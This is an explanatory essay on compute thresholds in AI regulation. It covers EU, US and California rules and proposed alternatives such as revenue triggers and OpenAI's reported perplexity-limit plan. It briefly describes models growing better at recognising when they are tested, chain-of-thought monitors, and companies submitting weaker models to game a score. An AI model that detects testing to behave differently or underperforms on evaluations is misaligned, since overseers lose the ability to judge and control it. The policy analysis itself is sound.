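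Training a model at the EU's compute threshold also costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), so most universities and small companies stay well below it. This matters if the duties are expensive, because a rule that applied to everyone might stop people from building harmless models.

A developer could avoid the rules by using less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that, with the same methods, this would also make the model less capable and so less risky. The developer could find better methods to make up for the lost compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion.

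They want the threshold to show the government which potentially risky models exist and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. A government can also require some precautions from every developer above the threshold, as long as it lets developers drop any that prove unnecessary. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Heim co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't an independent endorsement.

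### What compute leaves out

Hooker objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised private information, but these problems already appear in models far below either threshold. When she wrote in 2024, no model in use had reached the US threshold of 10²⁶. She thinks governments with few technical staff should say which future risks justify giving less attention to the models people already use.

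Heim and Koessler answer that the thresholds are meant to address large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. For example, discrimination law can apply to a biased hiring program of any size. This answers the complaint about existing harms well, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10²⁵ operations, and they admit that nobody knows the right level.

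It also isn't obvious which operations to count. Hooker warns that a vague definition creates loopholes once developers have a reason to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because post-training usually uses about 1% as much compute, though it used about 14% in the largest case they found among language models. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵, and counting the extra 1% used in post-training wouldn't reveal this.

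Post-training also uses more compute than it used to. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. The EU and California both count post-training compute, which now looks better than leaving it out. The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. If the developer distils a larger model, this includes the compute used to generate that model's answers, but the AI Act doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the larger model.

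Measures of training compute leave out the compute a model uses at inference, which also affects what it can do. The same models got further into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network when they had a larger token budget. Supporters of thresholds can reply that evaluators should use large token budgets when they test models above the threshold. That works for those models, but a smaller model that becomes dangerous only with a lot of inference compute may never get that test.

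Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, for two reasons that call for opposite changes. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in only 20 months, so a threshold that at first covers a handful of models soon covers dozens. A regulator might want to raise it to keep the workload manageable. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept both points and say regulators should update the figure as they learn more.

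Hooker's moving threshold would be a percentile of each year's models, which keeps the share of flagged models steady. But a threshold set at the top 5%, for example, would flag the same share of models whether none or half of them were dangerous. Developers also wouldn't know in advance whether their models would be flagged, because that depends on what other companies build. Regulators could fix the second problem by basing each year's threshold on the previous year's models.

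The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was written by a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group criticises relying on compute alone, since compute is a poor guide to how people use a model or what harm follows. But it considers compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, and recommends combining it with other measures. It also wants lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself, as well as change the threshold number. SB 53 follows the advice to combine measures.

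### How many dangerous models a threshold catches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that 20 of the 200 exceed a compute threshold. If 8 of the dangerous models are above the threshold, the flagged models include 8/10 = 80% of the dangerous ones, and 8/20 = 40% of the flagged models are dangerous. A regulator that tests only the flagged models would find one dangerous model for every 2.5 it tests, compared with one for every 20 if it tested all 200.

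The next year there are again 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and 20 above the threshold. But developers have found more efficient methods, so only 4 of the dangerous models are above it. The threshold now catches 4/10 = 40% of the dangerous models, and 4/20 = 20% of the flagged models are dangerous. The regulator does as much work as the year before but finds half as many dangerous models.

A regulator could lower the size threshold. If 10 models are dangerous and the lower threshold covers 60 models, including 9 of those 10, only one dangerous model goes untested, but 51 of the 60 tests are on harmless models.

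Keeping the number of dangerous models at 10 makes the threshold look a little worse than it is, because methods that make small models dangerous usually make large ones more capable too. Suppose instead that the number rises to 30, and that 16 of the 20 flagged models are dangerous. The threshold is then right about 80% of the models it flags, twice the percentage in the first year, but it misses 14 dangerous models instead of 2. A regulator who looked only at the flagged models would think the threshold was working better than before.

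### Other triggers

Testing what a model can do is the most direct alternative to a size threshold, but testing costs more than counting compute and happens later. Even testing just before release can be too late, because an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though it is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms that couldn't afford the duties. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would avoid SB 53's heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

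Spending on AI research would be a better test for a company like that. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should regulate the largest developers instead of individual models. A spending threshold would cover a company's internal experiments, and the company couldn't avoid it by training several models just below a compute threshold. It would still miss a small group that downloads an open model and spends little making it dangerous.

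The number of users indicates how many people an ordinary failure could affect. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to cover the most widely used models. But a model has no users until it is released, and a criminal group needs only one copy to misuse it.

How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. In the second year of the example, 10 models are dangerous, and 4 of them are above the original threshold. Suppose a quick automated test of the 180 models below the threshold flags 5 of the 6 dangerous ones and 17 harmless ones. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 models above the threshold come from high-revenue companies, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones.

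| Trigger | Models flagged | Dangerous models caught | Flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original compute threshold | 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Lower compute threshold | 60 | 9 of 10 | 15% |
| Original threshold or a positive quick test | 42 | 9 of 10 | 21% |
| Original threshold and high revenue | 12 | 3 of 10 | 25% |

Requiring a model to meet both a compute and a revenue threshold reduces the burden but can only increase the number of dangerous models missed. Letting either compute or a quick test trigger further scrutiny catches as many dangerous models as the lower threshold and needs 18 fewer full examinations. The EU's system is closer to this either-or approach, because the Commission can designate a model that the compute threshold misses. How well it works will depend on whether the Commission notices such models in time.

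### A limit on perplexity

All of these laws use size to decide who has extra duties. Pachocki's proposal goes further. He wants companies to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor what AI systems do. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), his example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour.

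Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as models become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. He also thinks AI systems could start producing major advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Free Press Journal reports that he expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. Companies would begin with one limit and a statement of what they must achieve before passing it, and eventually agree on a series of such limits.

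A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it accounts for improvements in training methods. If companies agreed to use no more than 10²⁶ operations and their methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years they could build models that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶. Better methods lower a model's perplexity, so a company would reach a perplexity limit sooner. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is exactly the right measure.

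But the limit would miss most of what post-training and longer reasoning add, so a company could stop just short of the agreed score and keep making its models more capable in those ways. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover these gains, but he hasn't settled which measurements to use.

Mistakes would also do more harm than they do with a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to extra tests. Companies would have to hold back useful models that may be safe if a perplexity limit is too strict, and they may build a dangerous model before anyone can monitor it if the limit is too loose. Pachocki himself doesn't know which abilities will appear at which score, so there is no good basis yet for choosing a limit.

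### Support so far, and what remains open

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hopes the field can agree on common limits. He connected it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which AI companies promised to develop safety standards. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and asked other companies to publish their scores.

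Microsoft's support is narrower than Altman's. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, backed OpenAI's openness, published a score for one Microsoft model and promised to keep sharing results on a common test. Suleyman doesn't commit Microsoft to stopping at any score in the statement Mowshowitz quotes. The Vanguard USA points out that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the plan.

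Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures when Mowshowitz reviewed the responses on 30 November. He urged it to do so or to explain why it thinks perplexity is a poor measure. But he noted that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legal quiet period until 14 December, which could make publishing new figures risky. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

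Pachocki hasn't named a first limit or a date. He also hasn't said who would decide whether a new monitoring method is good enough, which may be harder to agree on than the score. A company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to say it has met the milestone.

Nobody is responsible for checking perplexity scores either. A cloud company can count chip-hours from outside, but checking perplexity requires access to the model and to text the model hasn't seen. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman had already accepted in September that coordination would mean telling third parties how capable each company's models are. An independent body could check the scores by keeping a private collection of new text and running every company's model on it.

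The choice of text would affect who has to stop first. Another company's model might predict OpenAI's code badly because it learned from different material, even if it is just as good at hacking, so that company could continue for longer under a shared limit. Companies normally want a low score, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. They could do so by leaving certain kinds of code out of the training data or by submitting a weaker version of the model for testing.

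The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has explained to employees three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every leading developer to agree. Hindustan Times also questions whether companies that publish their models' parameters would accept a cap. If they refuse and stay only months behind the best closed models, the companies that stop at the cap will have little time to develop better monitoring before somebody else exceeds the cap.
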